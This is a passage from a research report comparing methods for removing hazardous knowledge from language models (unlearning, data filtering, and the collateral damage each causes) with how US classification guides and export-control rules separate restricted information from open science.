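In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured whether the damage also reaches unrelated subjects. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. Before and after unlearning each set, they measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder to predict, on three kinds of text. Unlearning with gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity 5.20-fold on the forget set, 3.80-fold on other passages about the same subject, and 2.42-fold on passages about the other nine subjects. The increases followed the same order in all six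 combinations of two models and three unlearning methods.

Gradient ascent has no retain set to limit the damage, so these figures are close to a worst case. With the other two methods, perplexity rose by a factor of at most 1.65 even on the forget set. Because perplexity can rise without any loss of usable knowledge, Su and colleagues also tested the Llama models changed by gradient ascent with multiple-choice questions on the same passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects. At least with this crude method, accuracy fell nearly as much on unrelated subjects as on related material.

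They then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning, using a ratio that compares harm to some other text e with harm to the forget set f:

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

PPL is perplexity. A ratio of 0 means that unlearning did not affect the other text, and a ratio of 1 means that it affected the other text as much as the text it targeted. The average figures for Llama above give ratios of roughly 0.8 for the same subject and 0.5 for other subjects.

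Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict this ratio from 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their length and variety. The most informative single feature was the distance between the two sets in a space where similar texts lie close together. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings on subjects left out of training ranged from about 0.5 to 0.93, depending on the language model and unlearning method. That is accurate enough for a developer to discard the riskiest forget sets before a full unlearning run.

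They tested neither RMU nor hazardous text. If the same pattern holds for weapons knowledge, removing it would probably damage the permitted science that people most want to keep, because that science lies closest to the forget set.

### When one question falls on both sides

Distance is less useful when a single question belongs on both sides of the boundary. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. This is an ordinary medical question, but the toxin in Botox can also be used as a weapon, so it is unclear how a model should respond after successful unlearning.

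Their benchmark approximates such cases by joining two questions in one prompt. They rewrote WMDP's biology and chemistry questions as open-ended ones and attached to each a college-level question from one of seven subjects, such as astronomy or sociology. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the college question reappeared in the changed model's answer. With gradient ascent, the score was 0.23 for the college question alone and 0.06 when it followed a hazardous one. Scores for the other four methods in this test also fell by more than two thirds.

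Unlearning may not have caused all of that drop. Hu and colleagues don't report how the unmodified model scores on the joined questions, and it might also give a shorter or differently worded answer when it has two things to explain. The score counts matching words in sequence, which they admit is far from a perfect measure of a good answer.

Their second test avoids these problems. They took MMLU questions on all subjects and replaced one wrong answer with a term that is common in the forget papers. An algebra question might then have a biological term among its options, which should make the question easier, if anything. Accuracy after RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while accuracy after the other methods stayed within about two points. RMU had apparently made the model malfunction wherever the forget set's vocabulary appears, and people in a hospital or biology department would use that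 vocabulary all day.

Kale and Harris built ConceptGuard, a benchmark of 2,583 pairs, each matching a harmful use of a concept with a benign use of the same concept. The pairs cover 68 concepts, most often cybersecurity. They took the harmful answers from an existing collection written by an older model, GPT-3.5, and had GPT-5 write a benign counterpart to each. They trained models on both halves and then applied unlearning to the harmful half. Another model scored the resulting answers from 0 to 1. Their measure, contextual separation, is the average helpfulness of the answers to benign questions minus the average harmfulness of the answers to harmful ones.

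On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU reached a separation of 0.31, the best of the four unlearning methods, while a model trained only on the benign half reached 0.62. About half of the gap comes from less helpful benign answers (0.52 against 0.67), and the rest from remaining harmful answers (0.21 against 0.05). In another model family, RMU's separation rose from 0.26 with 3 billion weights to 0.53 with 32 billion.

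A developer can't easily tell in advance which concepts will separate well. For example, automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest model of that family, but among the three worst for all four methods on Llama.

ConceptGuard leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so its results concern fraud, disinformation and similar harms. Different models wrote its two halves, so a method could partly tell them apart by style. Real hazardous and harmless papers would differ less in style, because the same scientists often publish both in the same journals.

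### A method aimed at the overlap

Ronchetti used these pairs to design a method specifically for the borderline. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning first runs benign questions from the same fields through the model and records the activations. It then finds the directions that account for most of their variation, in this case 95%, and forbids any change that acts along those directions. If the columns of V are the protected directions, the method builds the matrix

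$$P = I - VV^{\top}$$

and replaces a proposed weight change ΔW with ΔWP. For an activation h that lies entirely within the protected directions, Ph is zero, so the change has no effect on it. The method then trains the model to predict hazardous text badly, using only the directions that remain.

In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the benign questions took up on average only 8% of the available dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for the edit. But the guarantee covers only the directions that those particular questions used, and the 5% of variation outside them is not protected.

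The test used four small models released in 2025 and 2026, with WMDP's computer security texts as the forget set. The last column of the table shows how many of 519 benign questions from ConceptGuard the changed model did not refuse.

| Model | WMDP computer security | General knowledge (MMLU) | Benign questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% | 100% |
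| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% | 100% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% | 99.8% |

The method removed hardly any hazardous knowledge from the first three models. Instead, it changed how often they complied with harmful requests. Qwen's compliance rate fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, but SmolLM, which had almost never refused such requests, still almost never did. Granite's hazardous knowledge score fell by 10 points, but its general knowledge score fell by 20.

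Granite's results also show that the last column is a poor measure of collateral loss, because it records whether a model answers and not whether the answer is right. Granite lost most of its advantage over guessing on MMLU but still answered nearly every benign question. Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mostly steers models towards refusal, and that the two scores fall together wherever the hazardous one falls substantially. The study did not compare the method with RMU, so it isn't clear whether protecting the borderline in this way improves on the older results.

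### Filtering words instead of documents

Pretraining data filtering avoids some of this loss because it doesn't require removing hazardous knowledge from weights that also serve other purposes. It still loses permitted knowledge when the filter discards permitted text. Rathi and Radford measured that loss in their medical experiments, using biology as the neighbouring subject, on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

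The researchers compared document filtering with two ways of filtering tokens. In the first, the model reads the medical tokens, but training never rewards it for predicting them. The second also replaces those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them. In mid-sized models, token filtering kept its advantage over document filtering as the researchers varied each filter's strictness to catch between 3% and 50% of the training text.

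The difference grew with model size. For the largest models, replacing tokens reduced medical ability as much as the 7,000-fold cut in computing power described in the first section. Filtering whole documents reduced it only as much as a cut of about 30-fold. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance.

Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly but did not change scores in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. The loss is again concentrated next to the boundary, but it is far smaller than the loss RMU caused in virology. The two results aren't directly comparable, because medicine and biology may be easier to separate than hazardous and ordinary virology. Biology is a large field with its own literature, so a filter for medical text can remove much borderline material without making biology text scarce.

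These results also depend on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. To test the effect of worse labels, they flipped some of its decisions at random and trained new models on the resulting data. By their formula, flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases like this made the filter much less effective, but further increases made less difference once the error rate was already high.

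Removing uncertain cases too, the remedy described in the first section, made the models somewhat worse at everything else. If a developer insists on removing the target knowledge, labelling errors therefore cause the loss of other knowledge. Random errors probably do less damage than real ones, because human and machine labellers tend to err on borderline text, where both kinds of mistake are most harmful.

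A token-level filter doesn't need token-level labels. When Rathi and Radford trained a token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, the filter was only slightly worse. Token classifiers also outperformed the weaker classifier that had labelled their training data, but document classifiers did not. This could be useful for weapons knowledge, where few people are qualified to label text and it is undesirable to show them every passage.

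### Is a narrow boundary enough?

A developer could keep collateral loss low by removing only knowledge about weapons and leaving the surrounding science in the model. Researchers disagree about whether this removes enough capability to be worth doing.

Chen and colleagues reported that Anthropic's published filter cut the model's advantage over guessing on WMDP by a third without measurable harm elsewhere. An Anthropic employee who works on misuse later said the company did not think filtering was the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. According to the employee, removing only information directly related to such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do in those fields. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. The employee doubted that the reduction in risk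 would outweigh the loss to beneficial research, and added that gaps in what models learn in training will matter less as models increasingly look things up.

The company gave no figures for these claims about its own work, and some were expectations about what further work would show. A researcher on *Deep Ignorance* replied that outsiders could not judge the claims without knowing how careful the filter was, which tests the company used, and whether it had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Another question was whether Anthropic had replaced the discarded documents with harmless ones from the same field. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding extra general biology material made up for most of the damage to permitted knowledge. Even so, the same researcher expected simple filters to struggle with precise removal.

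The good *Deep Ignorance* scores are weaker evidence than they first appear that a boundary can be drawn with little loss of permitted knowledge. The project's check on harmless biology left out virology, where RMU did its worst damage, and its filter discards more than 8% of all documents, which is too broad to count as a narrow boundary around weapons. The medical experiments don't support a narrow boundary either, since they removed a whole field.

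The two sides also define "enough" differently. *Deep Ignorance* aimed to make a small, openly released model fail a test of knowledge and keep failing it after hostile retraining. Anthropic wanted its far more capable models to be of no real help to someone planning an attack, even with search tools. A narrow filter could meet the first standard but not the second. None of these studies settles the matter, because none varied the definition of the hazardous subject from narrow to broad while keeping the model and the tests the same. Such an experiment would also have to include the subjects just outside each boundary, which most of the published averages hide.

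Some of the disagreement is about who should lose access to permitted knowledge. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher suggested that relatively few scientists need dual-use knowledge from a model, so a developer could train one model on filtered text for the public and then train a copy on the missing material for registered biologists. Rathi and Radford favour a similar arrangement, and found that a developer could restore the removed knowledge without retraining from scratch. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed capabilities, and has also worked on confining dual-use knowledge to a removable part of the weights. Under any of these arrangements, registered specialists would lose much less knowledge to a broad boundary, but a virology student without special access would still have to use the model that lacks it.

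## How do security classification guides draw the line, and where have they failed?

A security classification guide is an official document that lists which information about a subject is secret, at what level and for how long. Like the term lists and trained classifiers that AI researchers use, it lets people apply a boundary they did not draw to documents that its authors never saw. United States agencies have written thousands of guides, and official inspectors publish some of the mistakes they find in them.

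The rules come mainly from presidential orders. Kosar (2009), in *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, traces them to one that Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940. Later presidents replaced it several times, and the current version is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It remained in force in February 2026, when the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification standards*, which explain how to apply its tests, were still based on it. That September, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* criticised Congress for leaving secrecy rules almost entirely to such orders.

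### The tests for making information secret

Under the order, information can become secret only if four conditions hold:

1. The person deciding has original classification authority, a power that comes from the president, directly or by written delegation.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources, or the development of weapons of mass destruction.
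4. The official reasonably expects unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage also sets the level. Information is Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

The categories are broader than they seem. One covers scientific, technological or economic matters "relating to the national security", which could include most of what a defence laboratory does. Most of the narrowing therefore has to come from the damage test, which has become stricter on paper. Officials must now be able to describe the damage, whereas a 1982 order, which the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reprinted, defined the same three levels without that requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations still doesn't require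 them to write the description down when they decide, only to be able to support the decision in writing if someone asks.

The Knight First Amendment Institute considers "damage to the national security" too vague to produce consistent decisions. It reports that the State Department sometimes approves a document for release and the CIA then insists that it stay secret. Both agencies work under the same executive order, so the difference must come from how their staff read it.

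Under the order, officials must also leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, and choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about the level. Under the 1982 order, by contrast, staff had to protect doubtful information until an authorised official decided, and at the higher level if the level was in doubt. The two orders could produce quite different boundaries from the same definition of damage. The very low cutoff that O'Brien and colleagues set for their classifier is closer to the 1982 rule.

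It is hard to know how much the current rule changes in practice. The order gives nobody the right to challenge a decision in court, and the rule applies only when an official has doubts.

Officials may not classify basic scientific research unless it is clearly related to national security. This rule keeps most astronomy and botany unclassified, but it doesn't settle dual-use cases. A study of how a virus spreads can be basic research and also be clearly relevant to weapons, so the official still has to estimate the damage from disclosure.

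### What a guide entry contains

The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) gives the most detailed public instructions for writing a guide. Writers first find out what is already published at home and abroad, what other countries know, and how long the United States could expect to keep any advantage. They then divide the subject into "elements of information", each with its own row in a table.

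Here is an invented guide for the *Heron*, an imaginary navy supply ship that works in polar waters:

| Element of information | Level | Reason | Declassify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Heron* carries supplies through ice | Unclassified | | |
| Date the *Heron* will reach a port, before it arrives | Confidential | Military operations | On arrival or on 1 June 2030, whichever comes first |
| Thickest ice the *Heron* can break | Secret | Capabilities of a system | 1 June 2036 |

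The reason must be one of the order's eight categories. The duration depends on how long the information will stay sensitive, so a Secret item can expire before a Confidential one. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date or event, the standard period is ten years. The maximum is 25 years, except for information that would reveal a human source or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

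Each secret item also needs three short statements. For the ice thickness, the "Value" statement might be that the limit determines which routes the ship can use. The "Damage" statement would describe what a rival could do with the figure, such as predict where the ship cannot go. The "Unclassified" statement would give what staff may say in public, such as that the ship "can operate in ice". The damage statement partly fixes the weakness in the regulation, because the official now has to write the harm down.

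The manual forbids assigning a range of classification levels to an item. An entry such as "performance of the *Heron*: Unclassified to Secret" would leave each reader to decide which details were secret. One reader might mark a recruitment brochure Secret because it mentions ice, while another might publish the ice thickness. The manual warns that entries with too little detail lead to both overclassification and underclassification, because users start making their own interpretations.

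It also requires a guide to list what is not secret, as the first line of the example does. These lines serve the same purpose as the near misses in Peleg and colleagues' retain set. Without such lines, a user knows roughly where the secret material is but has to guess where it stops.

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge who wrote a long study of classification principles, distinguished subjective secrets from objective ones. Subjective secrets, such as the *Heron*'s arrival date, exist only because somebody made a decision. An outsider can't work out the date from physics, and the navy can change it if it leaks. Objective secrets can be discovered independently by anyone with enough skill. A good naval engineer, for example, might estimate the ice thickness from photographs of the hull. Facts of nature are the extreme case, because they are the same in every laboratory and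 nobody can change them after a leak. Hazardous scientific knowledge is nearly all objective, so it belongs to the class that is hardest to protect through official secrecy.

### One official decides and thousands apply the decision

Few people have the authority to make the original decision that something is secret. The *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts 1,661 across 19 agencies. It comes from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that inspects how agencies handle secrets. Almost everyone else who handles secrets does derivative classification, which means marking a new document according to a guide or the markings on its sources. They need no authority to classify, but they must follow the original decision whether or not they understand it.

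The Knight First Amendment Institute cites official counts for 2017 of 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original. Those are the latest figures available, because the oversight office stopped publishing government-wide totals when the agencies' data proved too poor to use. The proportions still indicate how widely an error can spread, since staff may repeat one official's badly worded guide entry in thousands of documents.

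Some rules for derivative work also push towards more secrecy. When a new document draws on several classified sources, the writer must give it the longest period of secrecy among them. If nine facts in a report are due for release next year and a tenth in twenty years, the whole report stays secret for twenty years.

Portion marking limits this effect. The order requires agencies to show which parts of a document are classified and at what level, so that a reader can reuse the rest. If only a small part is classified, the writer should put it in a separate annex if practicable. These rules depend on busy people marking each paragraph correctly. In a report on official use of the messaging app Signal, the DoD Inspector General (2025) recommended that Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, review its procedures to make sure staff do so.

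WMDP's biology forget set consists of whole papers and has no equivalent of portion marking. Rathi and Radford's token labels are much closer to what the order requires.

### What inspectors found

In fiscal year 2024, the oversight office examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department, and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Eight had deficiencies. Two did not give a classification level for each item, one did not properly specify when secrecy would end, and two lacked a signature or did not name the right official. Three gave no specific reasons or left the classification decision to the reader.

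The inspectors also checked 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, and others concerned the block of text that records who classified a document and for how long. A document can have such a fault and still contain a genuine secret, so the figure doesn't measure needless secrecy, though a missing source list makes it harder to check later whether the secrecy was justified. The sample was also small, and four of the five agencies mainly used secrets that other agencies had produced.

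Some guides went unused. One agency's guide met the requirements, but none of the employees the inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed. Four people there had the authority to make original classification decisions but had not made one in nearly 15 years. Another agency had given several people the same authority but had no guide.

Agencies must also review their own guides periodically. In the first government-wide review, agencies cancelled or consolidated 869 of 3,103 guides, or 28%, according to Price (2012), in *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews*. Ten years later, the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022) reported a reduction from 2,139 guides to 1,810.

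Reducing the number of guides doesn't necessarily reduce the number of secrets, because an agency may cancel a guide when a project has ended or when another guide now contains the same entries. The Defense Department's review appears to have done little to release information sooner. Across more than two thousand guides, reviewers shortened the period of secrecy once, lengthened it three times, and removed no exemptions from automatic release.

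In the same review, the department reported that each guide contained every required element, including a precise statement of each secret item. Two years later, the outside inspectors found far more fault, but they looked at different guides, mostly from other departments, so the two results don't directly conflict. Still, an agency that reviews its own guides has reasons to find them satisfactory.

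The review also led the US military's European Command to discover that some of its information systems had no classification guidance. The department's AI office considered writing one guide for AI across all the armed services. It decided this wasn't feasible because AI was changing too quickly and had too many uses, and because the sensitivity of a finished AI system might have little to do with the data or algorithms behind it. The office recommended general principles instead, with each programme writing its own specific entries.

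### Evidence of too much secrecy

Nobody has a reliable measure of overclassification, meaning secrecy that the rules do not justify. To measure it, an auditor would need to see a representative sample of secret documents and know what harm releasing each one could do. The best-known estimates come from people with long experience of the system. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classification decisions went too far. This was her impression, not the result of an audit, but she had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

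Officials agree that overclassification is a problem. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, still treats overclassification and poor standardisation as priorities in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The board points to records of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. A 7,000-word summary of intelligence reports and seventeen interview transcripts remained secret more than twenty years later, against the commission's stated wishes.

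Information stays classified partly because releasing it takes more work than continuing to protect it. A reviewer may have to consult every agency whose information appears in a file, and each of those may consult others. The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes fining senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and rewarding staff who successfully challenge a decision. The order already encourages such challenges and forbids retaliation, but a challenger must have access to the secret, and the historians or scientists who would benefit from its release usually don't.

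### Restricted from the moment it exists

Congress set a different rule for nuclear weapons information in the Atomic Energy Act. The 1954 version defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has removed from the category.

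Almost none of the executive order's tests apply to restricted data. No official has to decide that an item is secret or describe the damage its disclosure could cause, and the secrecy has no automatic expiry date. The definition also doesn't mention who produced the information, so on the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a restricted fact at home would have created restricted data. This is why lawyers call such information "born secret".

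This reverses the default under the executive order, where an item is unrestricted until an official classifies it and a new discovery may circulate before anyone considers it. Under the Act, an item is restricted until an official releases it, even if no guide mentions it. The drawback is that the category includes a great deal of harmless information, and people outside government may have no way to tell what they are forbidden to publish.

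*The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, tested the rule in 1979 when it planned to print an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on the principles of the hydrogen bomb. Morland had no access to secret documents and had worked from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The article was meant to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The editors asked the Department of Energy to check a draft for accuracy. The department replied that the draft contained restricted data, and when the editors refused to remove the data, the government went to court.

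The government argued that the Act covered Morland's conclusions even if every source was public. In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred the magazine from printing the article. Warren accepted that much of the material was already available, but found that the article also contained important ideas that were not, and that it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously harm press freedom, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war.

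The ban lasted about six months. In the spring, a researcher working with the American Civil Liberties Union found weapon design reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified them by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, set out similar ideas in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, the government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. The appeals court never decided whether the government could lawfully use the Act to silence someone who had relied only on public sources.

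The Los Alamos reports were mismarked, an ordinary error that inspectors still find. Hansen's letter is a more serious problem for the born-secret rule, because a court order against one determined outsider who can assemble a conclusion from public material doesn't stop the next one. The lawsuit even helped such outsiders by showing that Morland's article was close enough to the truth to worry the government.

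The information could still have been harmful. Warren was concerned with speed, and a rule that only delays a weapons programme may be worth having. A collection of public facts can also be more useful than the same facts scattered across a library, and the executive order lets officials classify such a compilation if it reveals something new. But neither the ban nor its collapse is evidence of how much time Morland's article would have saved a foreign government.

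### The case for the system

Critics and defenders of classification agree that some secrets are worth keeping. In mid-2026, President Trump said that the official Bill Pulte could declassify whatever he wanted. A former official then warned that careless releases could expose methods of breaking into computers, harm relations with other countries, or get people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). A source's death after a leak is a greater loss than a historian's wait for a file, which is one reason for officials to err toward withholding too much.

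Public evidence also makes the system look worse than it is. Inspectors can count missing signatures, but the public can't count the attacks that secrecy prevented. People outside government therefore can't tell from the audits whether the boundary does more good than harm.

Some of the limits appear to have had an effect. infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012) reports that 2,362 people had original authority in 2011, then the lowest number on record, and the 2024 figure is about 30% lower. Agencies also set a duration of ten years or less in 70% of their original decisions in 2011. These figures reveal little about the derivative documents that make up most of the total, but they suggest that officials will choose early expiry dates when the rules require them to think about duration.

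The inspections also found agencies where guides work. The Information Security Oversight Office gave one of the five agencies it inspected in 2024 high marks throughout, praising its training, meticulous guides, and searchable database of security records. The agency that did worst had one small team for several security programmes and could not keep its staff. Resources and support from senior managers seem to explain most of the difference.

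Several agencies have been trying to fix inconsistencies by merging their guides. The CIA (2012) already had a single comprehensive guide at the time of the first review. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, merged all of its guides into one in 2017. Staff can search it online and suggest changes, and the agency publishes a new version about every six months, whereas the Defense Department generally requires a review every five years. The National Security Agency set out to reduce 150 guides and 3,500 decisions to four guides, which required staff to resolve contradictions between old entries and write a damage statement for every secret item. Consolidation at that scale takes years, but it exposes disagreements that can go unnoticed indefinitely when guides are separate.

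### What a forget set could borrow

The single entry is the most useful part of a classification guide to borrow. Zhu and colleagues started from the name of a field, such as "biosecurity", which would be far too broad for an entry under the Defense Department's manual. An entry for a forget set would instead identify one piece of knowledge narrowly enough for two specialists to agree on whether a passage contains it. It would also list the nearest knowledge that the model should keep. Someone would still have to turn each entry into labelled text, and a classifier trained on those labels would then do the derivative classification. If a passage were misclassified, a reviewer could at least check whether the entry or the classifier was at fault.

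Written reasons would make the entries easier to challenge. If Li and colleagues' judgement on viral vector research appeared beside each item, along with the expected damage and what the model may still discuss, a gene therapy specialist who disagreed could dispute the reasoning. A public version would need to leave out hazardous detail. The government has the same difficulty, since even unclassified guides are not for public release.

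Expiry dates would force developers to reconsider items as the science advances. Knowledge that only a few laboratories have today may be in textbooks in ten years, and removing it from a model would then hurt students more and hinder attackers less. The Defense Department's experience with AI suggests that five years is too long to wait in a fast-moving field. An agency can declassify a document with a decision and some paperwork, but a developer has to train removed knowledge back into a model. A late addition to the list is harder still if the developer has already published the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

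The order's second test, which limits classification to information that the government owns, produced or controls, does not transfer to AI models. Government control makes secrecy possible because officials know roughly who has the documents. AI developers train on text that other people wrote and published, and the government could classify hardly any of the papers in WMDP's biology forget set under the order. Anything a developer removes from a model is still in the published literature, where a user can find it and paste it into a prompt.

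A developer avoids the conflict that made the *Progressive* case so difficult, because leaving an article out of a training set doesn't stop its author from publishing it or anyone else from reading it. A company can therefore choose a boundary that would be intolerable as a law, but people who lose access to useful knowledge may have no official way to challenge it.

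## How do export rules separate controlled technical data from open science, and where have they failed?

Official secrecy applies only to information that the United States government owns, controls or has produced. Companies and universities hold much of the knowledge behind advanced equipment, and the government restricts some of it through export rules, which cover information as well as goods. A company that needs a licence to send an engine abroad may also need one to send the engine's drawings.

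The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods and some less sensitive military ones on the Commerce Control List. In both systems, officials list items and then control the information that people need to make or use them. People applying the rules therefore have to judge only whether a fact belongs to a listed item, not whether it is dangerous in itself.

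### Technical data and technology

ITAR controls "technical data", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines mainly as information required for some stage in the life of a defence article, from design and manufacture to repair and modification. The definition excludes basic marketing information, anything in the public domain, and general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

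The EAR uses the term "technology" for information necessary for the development, production, use or upkeep of an item. This information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a conversation, or something a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

Some earlier ITAR wording was much broader and also covered "any technology that advances the state of the art" in a field of significant military use, according to the National Academies. Nearly every good research paper does this, so a scientist in such a field could hardly have known what was exempt.

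### The "required" test

A machine tool that makes a controlled part may also make bicycle parts, and most of what its operator knows is ordinary engineering. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) therefore limit many controls to "required" technology, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

The Bureau of Industry and Security explains "required" technology with an imaginary product X, which needs a licence only if it operates at 400 MHz or above. Technologies A, B and C together let a manufacturer reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E lets it reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required", even though nobody could build the controlled product without A, B and C.

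Suppose a factory manual for product X has five chapters, one on each of technologies A to E. The "required" test covers only the chapters on D and E, so the company could share the other three without a licence for product X's technology. D is still "required" even if it is also useful in a harmless product, because the definition allows different products to share such technology.

The "required" test is far more precise than selecting by topic. Selecting whole papers, as WMDP did for biology, is like restricting all five chapters of a text because the last two matter. A forget set built on the "required" test would leave out knowledge that is already enough for a permitted result and include only the knowledge that takes someone beyond it.

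But product X is an easy example because an engineer can measure 400 MHz, and many entries on the control list have no number. Military aircraft are controlled because they are designed "for military use", and the Bureau says that any technology peculiar to making such an aircraft then counts, "regardless of significance". Hazardous biology would usually be more like the aircraft than product X.

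The central phrase, "peculiarly responsible", is also unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, listed it among the terms to define. The list in the final version (2016) omits it, and the Bureau's August 2026 definitions have no entry for it. The closest thing to a definition is in a note on another term, "specially designed", which explains why a control on more specialised equipment does not cover a garage door opener. That note refers to a "direct and proximate causal relationship that is central or special", but exporters still have to decide how central the relationship must be.

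### Release to foreign nationals

Information can be exported without leaving the country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR have a similar rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.56 Release* covers spoken and written exchanges, as well as inspections of a defence article that reveal technical data.

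If a German engineer on a temporary visa reads a controlled drawing in Ohio, US export rules treat the colleague who shared it as having exported it to Germany. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents, and people with protected status. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

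Export rules can therefore control a drawing for one reader but not for another. A developer could do the same only by giving different users different models, as the *Deep Ignorance* researcher suggested for registered biologists.

### The exclusions for published information and open research

Two exclusions let most scientists ignore these rules most of the time. The first covers published information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology is outside the EAR once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Open subscriptions, public libraries, conferences and websites all qualify. Sending a manuscript to a journal also qualifies if it is meant to become public on acceptance.

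Under an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), a scientist needs no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal for publication, even in an area where exports to every country except Canada need one, because the planned publication would make the results public.

The ITAR's "public domain" is narrower. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the list of ways information can enter the public domain, which includes bookshops, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Websites aren't on the list, and its general entry for public release in any form applies only "after approval" by the relevant government department.

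The other exclusion is for fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and on which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The results are outside the EAR as long as the researchers intend to publish them.

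The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own trade secrets or briefly delays publication to protect a patent, but it is lost if the sponsor can forbid publication, at least until that restriction expires. The exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled technology used in it, so a laboratory doing entirely open work may still need a licence before a foreign student can use a company's confidential manual.

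| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | State Department | Commerce Department |
| Controlled information | Technical data on defence articles | Technology for listed items |
| Posting it on an open website | Counts as public release only after government approval | Usually ends control |
| Fundamental research | At accredited US colleges and universities | In any organisation, if the researchers are free to publish |

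Both exclusions depend on how people treat the information, regardless of the harm it could do. A worrying result in an open journal is exempt, but a company may need a licence to export a routine manufacturing tolerance that it keeps private.

### Why the government exempted open science

Part of the reasoning comes from a 1976 study for the Pentagon, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*. It is usually called the Bucy report after its chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. Four groups studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, and all four concluded that the government should concentrate export controls on design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things".

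They then ranked 17 ways a company might pass technology to another country by effectiveness. Building a complete factory ranked near the top, along with joint ventures, technical exchanges with continuing contact, and licences that included extensive teaching. Trade exhibits and commercial literature were at the bottom, in a group that the report marked for decontrol. In the most effective methods, the giver actively helped, and the receiver could ask for specific information, apply it, learn from the result, and come back with further questions, often for years.

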